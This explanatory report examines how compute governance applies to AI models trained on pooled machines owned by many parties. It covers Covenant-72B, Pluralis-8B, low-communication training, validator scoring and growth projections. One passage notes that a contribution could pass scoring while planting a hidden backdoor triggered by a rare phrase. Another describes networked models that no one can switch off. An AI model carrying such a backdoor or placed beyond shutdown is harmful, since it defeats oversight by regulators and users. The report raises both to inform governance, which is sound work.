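# Who governs an AI model trained on pooled computing power that no one owns

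## What compute governance relies on and what pooled training changes

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. In compute governance, governments oversee AI by monitoring, counting or restricting the chips and data centres that large models need. The approach developed on the assumption that a single company trains a large model on a very large cluster of chips that it owns or rents. Some developers now instead invite many independent parties to connect their machines over the internet and train one model together, as volunteers or for payment in cryptocurrency.

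A regulator may not know whom to hold responsible for a model trained on pooled computing power. Suppose a capable model appears online, something about it worries the regulator, and its makers are scores of separate parties in several countries. For an ordinary model, the regulator would write to the company. Here it could contact the people who wrote the training code, those who lent machines, whoever scored and paid for their work, or the cloud firm that stored the files, but each could reply that somebody else is responsible. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case close to this, a language model with at least 70 contributors who could be counted only by their identifiers on a blockchain (a shared public ledger).

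### Training, FLOP and clusters

A language model consists of millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets those numbers over many rounds. In each round, the chips run the model on a batch of text and compare its predictions with the real continuation. They then calculate a small correction to each weight, called a gradient, that would have reduced the error, and apply these corrections. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, went through about 235,000 rounds, according to calculations in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

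Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. They give a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each text token, meaning a word or part of one. Making the prediction takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections takes about four. The start-up Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens, so the run took about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

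Developers pack chips together because the chips must exchange data constantly. After each batch of training data, the chips combine their corrections so that every copy of the model stays the same, and one slow or broken chip holds up all the others. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, which is hundreds to thousands of times slower. For a model with billions of weights, one exchange over a home connection takes tens of minutes, while a whole training step in a data centre can take less than a second. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 by ordinary methods over 60-megabit home connections would have taken 5,000 years.

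Owning the hardware also makes faults easier to handle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy, but nobody can do that with a stranger's computer. Pooled training of models with billions of weights became practical only as researchers found ways for machines to exchange far less data, far less often, and for training to continue when machines drop out.

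### The four properties

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for governing AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute matters because models have reliably become more capable as developers used more of it. The amount used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. They also argue that compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy data, code or a finished model at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects, and capacity in use by one person is unavailable to others. They conclude that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

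Large clusters can be detected because they are conspicuous. By one estimate, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields. A reporting rule in the United States relied on this. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and the Trump administration revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that threshold would take roughly 100,000 H100s at their peak rate. The order counted machines as a cluster only if they were in a single data centre and connected by links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A pooled network could in principle gather that many chips without having to report them, because its machines are in many buildings and use ordinary internet connections.

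Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. Most AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that market outside China. This is the basis for the proposed "know your customer" checks, which banks already carry out. The cloud company would find out who is renting very large amounts of compute, report it, and cut off any customer who breaks the rules.

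Officials can also count chips, look up their speed and add up the operations in a training run. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none of them has built an independent way to check those figures.

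TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors in data centres. American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment work through these few firms. An international register of AI chips, which Sastry and colleagues discuss as a possibility, would also depend on them.

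Sastry and colleagues noted that training spread over many sites or lower-quality chips might undermine detection. They also recommended exempting consumer hardware from compute governance to protect privacy. In early 2024 this seemed to sacrifice little oversight, since they judged it technically infeasible to train large models on widely scattered gaming chips. In July 2026 Avraham and colleagues reported that 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, had trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. By the six-operations rule the run took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly 400 times less than the EU's threshold. The exemption therefore still sacrifices little oversight, but regulators can no longer justify it by claiming that such training does not work.

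### Many sites or many owners

Companies have also begun to spread training over several sites, for a quite different reason: it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, complain that policy debates confuse this with the work of volunteer and cryptocurrency networks, and propose separate names. Distributed training, in their usage, runs across physically distant pools of compute while one central entity coordinates it. Decentralised training draws on compute from a community and has no central coordinator. They place both in a grid of parties and locations:

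| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Centralised: xAI's Grok 3 | Distributed: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| **Many parties** | Multi-party centralised: hypothetical | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1 |

The grid fits real cases better than the definitions do. INTELLECT-1 had many contributors in many places, but Lidin and colleagues class it among the runs that admitted only approved participants, which means someone controlled who could join. Kryś and colleagues concede that no training protocol was fully decentralised when they wrote. A year later, Avraham and colleagues still said their own run "was not decentralized", because it needed machines belonging to their company, Pluralis Research. The rest of this report therefore uses "pooled training" for the bottom right-hand corner of the grid, where many independent parties contribute machines over the internet, whether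 or not anyone coordinates them.

Reassurance about distributed training, in which a company links its own data centres, does not carry over to pooled training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* both concern the first arrangement, and the latter covers a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about such runs were overstated. They said that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for a frontier model, that each site would still be too big to hide, and that laying cables between sites would involve visible construction. A regulator would therefore still know which company to contact.

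Pooled networks need no new cables or large sites, and their members may own only a few chips each. The only part of Heim and Pilz's argument that still applies is that a frontier model takes a great deal of compute. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI told Transformer that the internet was also too slow and unreliable for frontier training. By December 2025, Epoch AI had come to think the technical obstacles could be overcome, but it doubted that pooled networks would gather enough machines this decade. It added that many proposals for regulating AI depend on these networks staying far behind the frontier.

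### Three kinds of pooled network

Pooled networks differ in what contributors receive and in who may have the finished model. In a volunteer network, people lend their machines without payment. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives the example of the Hivemind project, where anyone may take the trained weights afterwards. One volunteer run that Long cites produced a small language model (72.5 million parameters) in 22 days. Volunteers can assemble a lot of hardware for a cause that appeals to them. The protein-simulation project Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, though Kryś and colleagues caution that AI training is a very different workload.

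Other networks pay contributors in their own cryptocurrency (a token incentive) and publish the weights for anyone to download. Contributors to Covenant-72B, for example, received rewards through the Bittensor blockchain, and the model has an open licence.

Long, who works at Pluralis, argues that the weights must stay inside the network, which would sell access to the model and share the proceeds. If anyone could download the model, he says, a company with an efficient data centre would serve it more cheaply than the network can, and the people who paid for the training would earn nothing back. Covenant-72B shows that a network can attract paid contributors without withholding the weights, but it is unknown whether one could do so for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

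*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep a model's weights inside a network of strangers. The method splits the model into consecutive stages and gives each participant only a part. A participant could still collect every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining. So at intervals the participants multiply the outgoing weights of one stage by a random invertible matrix T, and the incoming weights of the next stage by its inverse T⁻¹. The two matrices cancel, so the complete model computes exactly what it did before, but stages copied at different times no longer work together.

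In tests on models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left performance practically the same, and repairing a mismatched copy took at least 60% of the text tokens needed to train from scratch. Theft is therefore still possible but requires a lot of training, and nobody has shown that this protection works at the scale of a frontier model. In the Pluralis run of 2026, no contributor held all the stages, but the company's own machines saved copies of them, so the company could apparently assemble the full model.

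### What gives way and what holds

The supply chain is concentrated whether a network trains on gaming cards or data-centre chips, because both depend on much the same few suppliers. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain relevant, because the new methods change how developers arrange compute rather than how much they need. But the controls do little about chips already in private hands, and the American rules of 2022 and 2023 exempted gaming chips.

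Compute also remains quantifiable in pooled training, and in one respect it becomes easier to quantify. Companies often keep the size of their models secret, while organisers who recruit strangers tend to publish the number of parameters and the training data, from which anyone can work out the total compute used. If the weights are open, outsiders can also check the parameter count against the model itself. It is harder to decide whom to attribute that total to.

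Detection and exclusion are hardest in volunteer networks. A gaming computer in a bedroom attracts no attention, no cloud company controls the owner's access to the chip, and there is no payment to block. The members are therefore not easy to find, although the run usually is, since its organisers have to advertise for members.

Token-paid networks with open weights give an authority more to work with during training. The organisers of Covenant-72B expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, which few people have at home, and the blockchain records contributors' identifiers, though not their names. Once the weights are published, the authority has much less to work with. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a large model may take only a few dozen chips, too few for compute governance to detect reliably.

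If the weights stay inside the network, the model cannot spread by copying, so monitoring the machines that run it remains useful. But those machines belong to many people who earn money by keeping them on, and no single owner can switch the model off. Long calls this the "no-off problem" and considers it the most significant long-term risk of his own proposal. He still believes that such networks would make AI safer overall, because the training recipe and data would be public and no one company or state would control the model. The public recipe and data would be an advantage over today's leading companies, but outside researchers could not download and examine the weights as they can with an open model.

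An authority dealing with a pooled run must first understand how the machines cooperate and how the network checks their work, then estimate how large the run is or could become, and then find out who can actually change, pay for or stop it. It cannot say who owes the duties in AI law until it has done all three. Monitoring, export controls and sanctions, liability for harm, and the decision to halt the run or withdraw the model all depend on those answers.

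## How a model is trained across many untrusted machines

The machines in a pooled run exchange data over slow links, and they belong to strangers who may be careless or dishonest. Engineers have developed methods for working around both problems, and the methods they choose determine what each participant holds, what it can see and what it can spoil. Covenant-72B was the largest pooled run on record when its developers described it in March 2026. They combined several of these methods, and their figures show how much each one saves.

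### Synchronising less often

Machines usually share the work of training through data parallelism. Each machine processes its own part of every batch, and none can continue until all of them have averaged their corrections to the model.

One set of corrections is as large as the model itself. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion weights, so at 32 bits each, one set is 2.3 trillion bits. Sending it would take 10.8 hours at 60 megabits per second, which Epoch AI gives as a typical home upload speed. The run took about 186,000 steps, so sending one set per step would have taken 228 years for the uploads alone.

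One remedy is to let each machine train its own copy of the model for many steps before the copies are averaged. Researchers call this local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights using one random batch of data at a time. Federated averaging, a closely related method, trains models on data that must stay on people's own devices. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* that early versions did not scale well to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text.

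The version that worked for language models came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for distributed low-communication training), describe rounds with four steps:

1. Every node starts from the same shared weights, W.
2. Node i takes H training steps on its own data, without contacting anyone, and arrives at weights W_i.
3. It sends the difference, Δ_i = W − W_i, known as a pseudo-gradient because it plays the part of an ordinary gradient.
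4. The network averages the differences and moves the shared weights accordingly. It adds momentum, meaning that part of the movement from earlier rounds carries over.

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model of 150 million weights on eight nodes that synchronised once every 500 steps. Its perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point, was 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source replication, reports nearly equal results for the two methods (13.73 and 13.68). When Douillard and colleagues lengthened the interval between synchronisations from 50 steps to 1,000, perplexity rose by only 2.9%.

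Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 nodes, each with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each node trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then the nodes spent 8.3 minutes on average exchanging updates, so the chips were busy about 82% of the time. Later methods avoid most of that wait. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025), the nodes send one part of the model at a time, in 4-bit numbers, and keep training while the data travel.

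Covenant-72B's nodes synchronised every 30 steps. That alone would reduce the 228 years of uploading to about 7.6, which is still far too long.

### Compressing the updates

Engineers shrink an update by using fewer bits for each number (quantisation) or by sending only some of the numbers (sparsification). INTELLECT-1 used quantisation to send 8 bits per number instead of 32. Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, an algorithm by Sarfi and colleagues that adds both methods to local training. SparseLoCo divides the weights into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 largest changes in each block, and rounds each to one of four values, which takes 2 bits.

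Discarding 98% of the changes would lose a lot of information, so each node also keeps a private record of whatever it has not yet sent. Engineers call this error feedback. If e is the record, Δ the new update and C the compression, then:

sent = C(0.95e + Δ)

new e = 0.95e + Δ − sent

Suppose a weight needs to change by 0.3 every round, but the node sends only changes above 1. The record grows from 0.3 to 0.59 and then 0.86. In the fourth round it reaches 1.11, and the node sends it. The node therefore sends small but persistent changes late instead of dropping them.

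Sarfi and colleagues tested the method on a model of 512 million weights with eight nodes. Sending about 3% of the changes gave a final loss (the average prediction error, where lower is better) of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo, which sent every change, and 2.69 for data-parallel training. Sending the same number of changes chosen at random gave 2.98. Sending less unexpectedly beat DiLoCo, and Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the record of unsent changes serves the same purpose as DiLoCo's momentum.

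Lidin and colleagues state that the updates in Covenant-72B were more than 146 times smaller than "dense gradient communication". This is correct relative to a complete update at 32 bits per number. A block of 4,096 such numbers takes 131,072 bits, while the compressed block takes 896, because it keeps only 64 values and uses 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Compared with the 16-bit numbers that Sarfi and colleagues used for their data-parallel baseline, the updates are 73 times smaller. The factor of 146 also excludes the saving from synchronising only every 30 steps, which brings the total reduction in traffic to a factor of about 4,400.

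At 60 megabits per second, the compressed update takes 4.4 minutes to upload instead of 10.8 hours. Uploads take a total of 19 days over the run of 6,190 rounds.

### The Covenant-72B run

Covenant AI started the run on 12 September 2025, according to its progress post *Checkpoint-One*. In each round, the nodes trained for 20 minutes and uploaded their updates to storage they rented from Cloudflare, a cloud company. A validator selected the best updates, and every node then downloaded and averaged them and applied the result to its own copy of the model. At that pace, the run would have taken about three months.

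Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took only 70 seconds per round over links limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. These figures are inconsistent, because a compressed update is about 2 gigabytes. At those speeds, uploading one takes almost two and a half minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other nodes takes ten minutes. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times as fast, and much faster than most home connections.

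Each participant needed eight B200 data-centre chips, mainly for their memory, so the hardware was not domestic either. In this kind of training, every node must hold the whole model, the current corrections and two running averages for each weight. At 32 bits each, these four values would take 16 bytes per weight, or about 1.2 terabytes in total, while a high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes. Anyone could join without approval, but very few people could afford the hardware. The run is therefore no evidence that home computers can train a model of this size.

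The figure of about 20 participants in some accounts refers to a single round, and the figure of more than 70 in others refers to the whole run. The organisers capped the number of updates accepted in each round at 20. On average, 24.4 nodes submitted an update each round and the validator accepted 16.9. Nodes came and went, and at least 70 different blockchain identifiers contributed in total. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because an identifier can change hands. But one person can register several identifiers, so the number of separate people or companies could be lower than 70.

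The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, counting six operations per weight for each text token (6 × 72.7 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens). That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. The token count is an estimate because, as Covenant AI explains, nodes send only their updates and can speed up their own software, so nobody sees exactly how much text they process. The published settings (6,190 rounds, 30 steps, 16.9 nodes and about 393,000 tokens per node and step) give 1.2 trillion tokens. An uncertainty of 10% would matter only for a run very close to a legal threshold.

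Lidin and colleagues compared the model with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it in its own data centres on 2 trillion tokens. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.6 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
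| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 32.7 |

Covenant-72B scores lower on five of the seven tests, though it used little more than half as much compute. Its lead on MMLU came from the last 1.3% of its training text, a selection of higher-quality material that included instructions, code and mathematics. Before training on that material, it scored 62.5. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, since the two models also differ in data and training recipe. Still, the results show that strangers on the internet can produce a model about as good as a leading open one of 2023.

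In his newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Anthropic co-founder Clark writes that the hardware amounts to about 160 chips, while frontier models take tens or hundreds of thousands. He still considers the technology important to track, and can imagine that many of the models running on people's own devices will come from such networks.

Covenant AI carried out the final stage, which turned the model into a chatbot, outside the network. During the pooled run, the organisers changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, once because fewer nodes than expected had joined and once because progress had stalled.

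### Checking strangers' work

A node that is paid for its updates has a reason to fake them. A validator can repeat the node's work and compare the results, but repeating one contribution to Covenant-72B in full would take another eight B200 chips for 20 minutes, so checking every contribution would double the computation needed for the run. Spot checks take less computation but miss more fakes.

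Results from honest machines also differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of operations affects the rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different chips and software add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies build up over many steps. The checker must therefore accept small differences, and a dishonest node can hide changes within that margin.

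Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, raise another objection. Recomputation presupposes that everyone follows the same recipe, so it would fail a node that found a better one or trained on extra data. Their system, Gauntlet, instead measures whether an update helps. The validator takes a sample of text D and calculates the model's loss L before and after applying a scaled-down version of the node's update:

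score = L(W, D) − L(W − βΔ, D)

Here β is a small factor, and a positive score means the update made the model better at predicting the sample. Computing the score only requires running the model on a little text, which takes far less computation than training it. Scores vary a lot from round to round, and the validator can test only a few nodes each time. It therefore ranks the tested nodes against one another and updates a long-term rating for each, much as chess federations do for players.

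A node could still avoid training by copying another node's update, since every node can read all the others'. To prevent this, the validator assigns each node its own portion of text and compares the update's score on that portion with its score on random text. An update trained on the assigned portion should score better there, while a copied update shows no such advantage over time. The validator also checks that the update arrived on time and in the right format, and that a few of the node's weights match the validator's. In the 2025 version, each failure cut part of the node's rating by a quarter, so repeated failures soon excluded the node.

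The rating determines whose updates enter the model and how much each node earns. Pay rises with the square of the rating, so someone with ten chips earns more by running one strong node than by registering ten weak ones. In Covenant-72B, the validator also scaled the updates to a similar size so no single node could dominate the average.

Somebody must also check the validators. Gauntlet ran on the Bittensor blockchain (before Covenant AI broke with it), where validators must stake cryptocurrency that they can lose if they act dishonestly or carelessly. Several validators score the nodes, and the blockchain combines their scores to set payments. But in the 2025 design, only the validator with the largest stake published the list of accepted nodes and the saved copies of the model that newcomers started from. Staking also deters only misconduct that others can detect. During the Covenant-72B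 run, the validators' machines sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave nodes out of sync with the shared model.

Lidin and colleagues (2025) concede that harmful behaviour could escape Gauntlet's scoring, and that one bad update might do damage before the node's rating falls. Gauntlet measures how well the model predicts ordinary text. An update could pass that test and still plant a hidden behaviour, such as a harmful response to a rare phrase. An authority should therefore not treat a good Gauntlet score as evidence that a contribution was safe.

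### Splitting the model between nodes

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, point out that local training still requires every participant to hold the full model. To include machines too small for that, a network has to divide the model. Language models process text through a series of layers, so each node can take a few consecutive layers, called a stage. The node receives intermediate results (activations) from the previous stage and passes its own results to the next. The corrections then travel through the stages in reverse order.

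The nodes cannot postpone this traffic, because each stage needs the previous stage's output before it can start. But as models grow, the traffic increases more slowly than the calculation. In SWARM, a system that Ryabinin and colleagues presented in 2023, doubling a model's width doubles the data passed between stages but quadruples the calculation within each stage, so a node with a given chip needs half as much bandwidth to stay busy.

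Pluralis plans for home connections as slow as 80 megabits per second, where SWARM's effect alone is not enough. Pluralis's Protocol Models restrict activations to a small set of directions, which makes them up to 100 times smaller. The company's 2026 run used about 51 numbers to represent each list of 5,120. Pluralis had already used the same approach in 2025 to train a model of 7.5 billion weights with volunteers.

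The 2026 run that produced Pluralis-8B is the main pooled pre-training run since Covenant-72B, and the one that comes closest to using home computers. Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages, with many nodes working on copies of each stage. Every 20 steps, the nodes in a stage averaged 5% of their weights, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps. Training continued while nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a centralised cluster of H100s. The final loss was close to that of a centralised reference run.

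Contributors to Pluralis-8B saw much less than contributors to Covenant-72B, who each held the entire model and could read everyone's updates. Pluralis-8B contributors could join only the five middle stages. Each of their graphics cards held only the weights of its own stage and received activations instead of text. Separate programs called trainers, which held no weights, supplied the text and passed the activations along.

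Pluralis also dealt with trust differently, by controlling admission and software instead of scoring each update. Its gatekeeper server checked that every new node was running the approved software, assigned it to a stage, and controlled how quickly nodes could join. The company kept the first and last stages for itself, and only its own machines averaged the weights. This control makes the run easier to protect and gives an authority an obvious company to approach.

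Toth and Oprisa propose removing most of the traffic between stages by giving each block of layers its own training target. A node can then train its block without waiting for the rest of the model. On a small collection of text, their model came close to an ordinary one, with a loss of 1.36 against about 1.32. In simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time. They have also trained over the public internet, but with only three host machines, so it is unclear whether the method would work for a large model.

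### Pooled reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. This method suits a pooled network because producing an attempt only requires running the model. Many nodes can download the current weights, generate attempts and send back the text, while a few well-connected machines update the weights.

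Nodes can generate attempts using weights that are two to five updates old, so they can keep working during a slow download. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 is the largest example that Epoch AI had found by December 2025. It further trained QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion weights, on attempts generated by more than 800 nodes. If all the attempts at a problem got the same score, Prime Intellect discarded them because they didn't show what to reinforce. The generating nodes used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model.

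A generating node still needs the full model, about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but not the much larger data needed to train it. It also has less influence than a node in a pre-training run, because it submits text rather than changes to the weights. For problems with a known answer, a program can check the result with almost no computation, although a correct answer does not prove that the node used the right model. Whoever runs the few updating machines decides which attempts count, so most participants in such a run have no direct control over the model.

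### What is lost as nodes are added

Averaging becomes less effective as the number of separately trained copies grows, because they pull the weights in partly conflicting directions. Douillard and colleagues saw no significant decline with up to 64 nodes, but each node they added also brought more data and compute. Later researchers kept the total data fixed and found a clear decline. In *LACCO* (2026), going from two nodes to 16 raised DiLoCo's loss from 2.94 to 3.14 in a model with 134 million weights, which corresponds to a perplexity about 22% higher.

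In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) tested DiLoCo with small models on up to 128 nodes. It fell further behind data-parallel training as they added nodes. They narrowed the gap substantially by combining updates in a new way that keeps a few dominant directions of change from outweighing the rest. The new method's advantage over DiLoCo grew with the number of nodes.

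Larger models lose less quality when trained this way. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that using eight nodes raised the loss by 3.9% in a model of 35 million weights but by only 1.1% in one of 2.4 billion. Sarfi and colleagues trained a model of 2 billion weights with SparseLoCo on 16 nodes and reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.34 for data-parallel training. How much quality Covenant-72B lost is unknown, because nobody has trained the same model on the same data in a data centre, and the cost makes it unlikely that anyone will.

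Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that spreading a run over eight nodes takes 1.5 times as much compute for the same quality. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre. That is a very long extrapolation from eight nodes, and Covenant-72B's training never averaged together more than 20 updates in a round.

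Download traffic also makes it harder for a SparseLoCo network to grow, because every node downloads every accepted update. With 200 contributors instead of 20, each node would download about 400 gigabytes per round. A network can avoid both problems by admitting only a few large nodes, as Covenant AI did. This also means an authority has fewer participants to find.

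## Estimating how large a pooled run can become

The size of a pooled run could be limited because the training methods stop working as models grow, or because the network fails to attract enough chips. Epoch AI considered both limits in December 2025, after reviewing more than 100 papers. It expected a shortage of chips to keep pooled networks behind the frontier (the most capable models of the time) this decade.

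### How far the methods could stretch

Epoch AI's case for feasibility starts from INTELLECT-1, a training run that used 6 × 10^22 FLOP. If the nodes had sent 4 bits per number instead of 8, and only a quarter of the numbers, the same connections could have handled a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the number of weights, so eight times the weights means about 64 times the compute. Nodes that kept training while their updates were in transit could handle a model twice as large again, which would quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

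Covenant-72B has since gone part of the way. It has seven times as many weights as INTELLECT-1, and its nodes compressed their updates much more than Epoch AI's example assumes. Epoch AI doesn't expect every method to work at scale or alongside the others, but it knows of so many that it doubts bandwidth will be the limit soon.

Memory is a separate limit unless the network splits the model between nodes. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes the largest test of splitting so far. His company, Macrocosmos, divided a model of 100 billion weights into 16 stages and trained it on 48 chips in five American data centres. Training ran at about 65% of the speed he would expect from chips in one place. But Macrocosmos rented all the machines itself, so this was distributed rather than pooled training. The company stopped the run after about two days to save money. By then the model had trained on 1.1 billion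 tokens, using 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or about a 700th of Covenant-72B's total. Announcements tend to start with the number of weights, but that number is a poor guide to how large a run was.

Pooled training also has to produce a good model for the compute it uses. INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, about the same as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model of similar date and compute. That suggests that training across 14 nodes causes a modest loss of quality for the compute used. The loss could be much greater with thousands of nodes.

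### The gap and the catch-up date

Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The top figure is presumably for Consilience 40B, a model from the start-up Nous Research. Covenant-72B has more weights but took slightly less compute, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest frontier run with a public estimate was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 1,000 times as much as the largest pooled runs.

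Pooled runs had been growing faster, by about 20 times a year since 2020 compared with 5 times for frontier runs. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold every year:

years to catch up = ln(gap) ÷ ln(pooled growth ÷ frontier growth) = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0

Epoch AI gives five and a half years. Rounding could explain the difference, since either a gap of 2,000 or pooled growth of 17.5 times a year would give exactly that figure. The choice of starting point matters more. The wait is 4.9 years measured from Consilience 40B and 6.5 years from INTELLECT-1.

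The growth rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI derives it from a 600,000-fold increase since 2020. If that increase took five full years, the rate is 14-fold a year rather than 20-fold, and catching up would take 6.6 years. The series also began with tiny runs of about 10^18 FLOP (6 × 10^23 divided by 600,000), which a single H100 could do in about an hour. A network can grow very fast from that size by recruiting a few dozen machines, but it cannot sustain that rate once further growth requires tens of thousands.

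Epoch AI also estimated that Templar, the largest active network it found, had an effective speed of 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second when it was training Covenant-72B. It estimated that a frontier data centre, such as Microsoft's site in Atlanta, was about 300 times as fast, at 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second.

Epoch AI's figure for Templar looks far too high. At that speed, Covenant-72B would have taken six days to train, but its rounds add up to about three months. Its average speed was therefore about 6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, and the data centre was about 5,000 times as fast. Epoch AI's figure may be closer to the chips' rated speed than to the speed they reached in training.

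Useful speed is far below rated speed in any pooled network. Avraham and colleagues' figures for Pluralis-8B imply that the connected chips had a combined rating of about 4 × 10^16 FLOP per second. The network processed 170,000 tokens per second, which is 8.8 × 10^15 FLOP per second of useful training, or 22% of the rating. A centralised cluster would have reached about 34% by the same measure. At the Pluralis network's speed, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take 1,800 years.

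### What volunteers could lend

The world has enough chips for a very large pooled run. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025, while the largest data centres, such as Anthropic's at New Carlisle, held about 300,000. It separately estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of that year. A network could therefore match New Carlisle with about 4% of the compute those five did not use. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that a run across 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute, which would raise the share to about 23%. Much of that capacity already does paid work, though, so not all of it is available for pooling.

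Epoch AI therefore looked at how much computing power people have pooled before. The record for volunteers is Folding@home's, at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. Over 100 days that gives:

2.43 × 10^18 × 100 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about the scale of GPT-4 or Llama 3, and well above any pooled run so far. The estimate is generous in one respect, because it treats all of the peak speed as useful training. At the 22% of peak speed that Pluralis achieved, the total would be under 5 × 10^24.

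It is also conservative, because graphics cards have improved since 2020. If 280,000 people, one for each of Folding@home's graphics processors, contributed machines as productive as those of the average Pluralis-8B contributor, they could do roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Nobody has trained a model on nearly that many nodes, and Folding@home reached its peak during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when millions of people wanted to help with research on the virus. A language model seems unlikely to attract volunteers on that scale.

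A longer run would help less than it might seem. A full year at Folding@home's peak speed would give about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Bitcoin and the case for paid networks

Long agrees that volunteers cannot compete with large companies. In 2024 he estimated that the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to buy by the end of that year would provide about 300 times as much compute as Folding@home at its peak, which he put at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per second. But he argues, citing Bitcoin as evidence, that a network that pays its members could gather far more compute than any company.

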